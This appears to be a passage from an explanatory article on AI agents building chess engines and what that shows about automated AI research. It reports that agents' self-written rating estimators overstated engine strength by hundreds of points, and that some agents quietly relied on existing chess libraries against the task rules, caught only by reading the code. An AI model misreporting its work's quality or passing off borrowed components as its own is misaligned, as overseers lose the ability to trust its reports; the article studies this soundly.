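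An AI-assisted engine can be much stronger with human direction and a neural network. In *Sable 1.6*, Dylan (2026) estimated a CCRL rating of about 3,200 for a new engine that uses its own NNUE network. One tester obtained about 3,356, but set the scale by assuming a rating of 3,800 for Stockfish, the midpoint of a range found through Google. The two figures are hard to compare, and neither separates the AI's contribution from the programmer's.

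Agents also have trouble estimating their engines' ratings. Acher and Jézéquel found that 15 of the 34 engines came with a program the agent had written to estimate playing strength. Eleven of these programs gave estimates that were about 200 to 1,100 points too high. An engine written in assembly language had an estimated rating of 2,481 but scored 1,403 in the independent tests.

Most agents had run very fast games, often with 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, and only 10 to 30 games against each opponent. With so few games, the standard error is around 300 rating points. Many also used a setting that weakens Stockfish to a chosen rating, but the setting was inaccurate at high ratings. On the researchers' computer, Stockfish set to 2,400 played at only about 2,050.

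Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' tests on 11 engines. Nine came within 150 points of the original estimates, but the new results still averaged 348 points above the independent ratings. The main problem was therefore the agents' method, since chance alone wouldn't have produced the same error twice. An agent that uses a rating this inaccurate to choose changes may keep useless ones, reject good ones or stop too early. Errors like this could slow self-improvement even when the agent can write good code.

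Some agents also failed to follow the task. Codex's first CSS engine used an existing Python chess library for the rules and CSS only to draw the board. A Rust engine relied on a library to represent the board and generate moves. The researchers caught both cases by reading the code, and couldn't have done so from the playing results alone. Automatic scoring in chess works well when people design the tests and check what the program is doing, but an automated researcher would have to do more of that itself.

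Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a November 2025 article for Epoch AI that the debate needs experiments more than further analysis of weak historical data. Ho's later article suggests ablations at larger scales, tests of how researchers perform when computation is scarce, and better estimates of gains after the main training. Randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers, for example, would separate the effect of computation from differences in skill. Few organisations could afford to test ideas at the scale of the leading models.

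Researchers could run a much cheaper version of this experiment in chess. Human programmers and AI systems would start from the same Stockfish code with the same number of test games, and independent testers would compare their engines. Triller's experiment had no human group with the same number of test games, so it can't show whether the AI or the supply of test games limited progress more.
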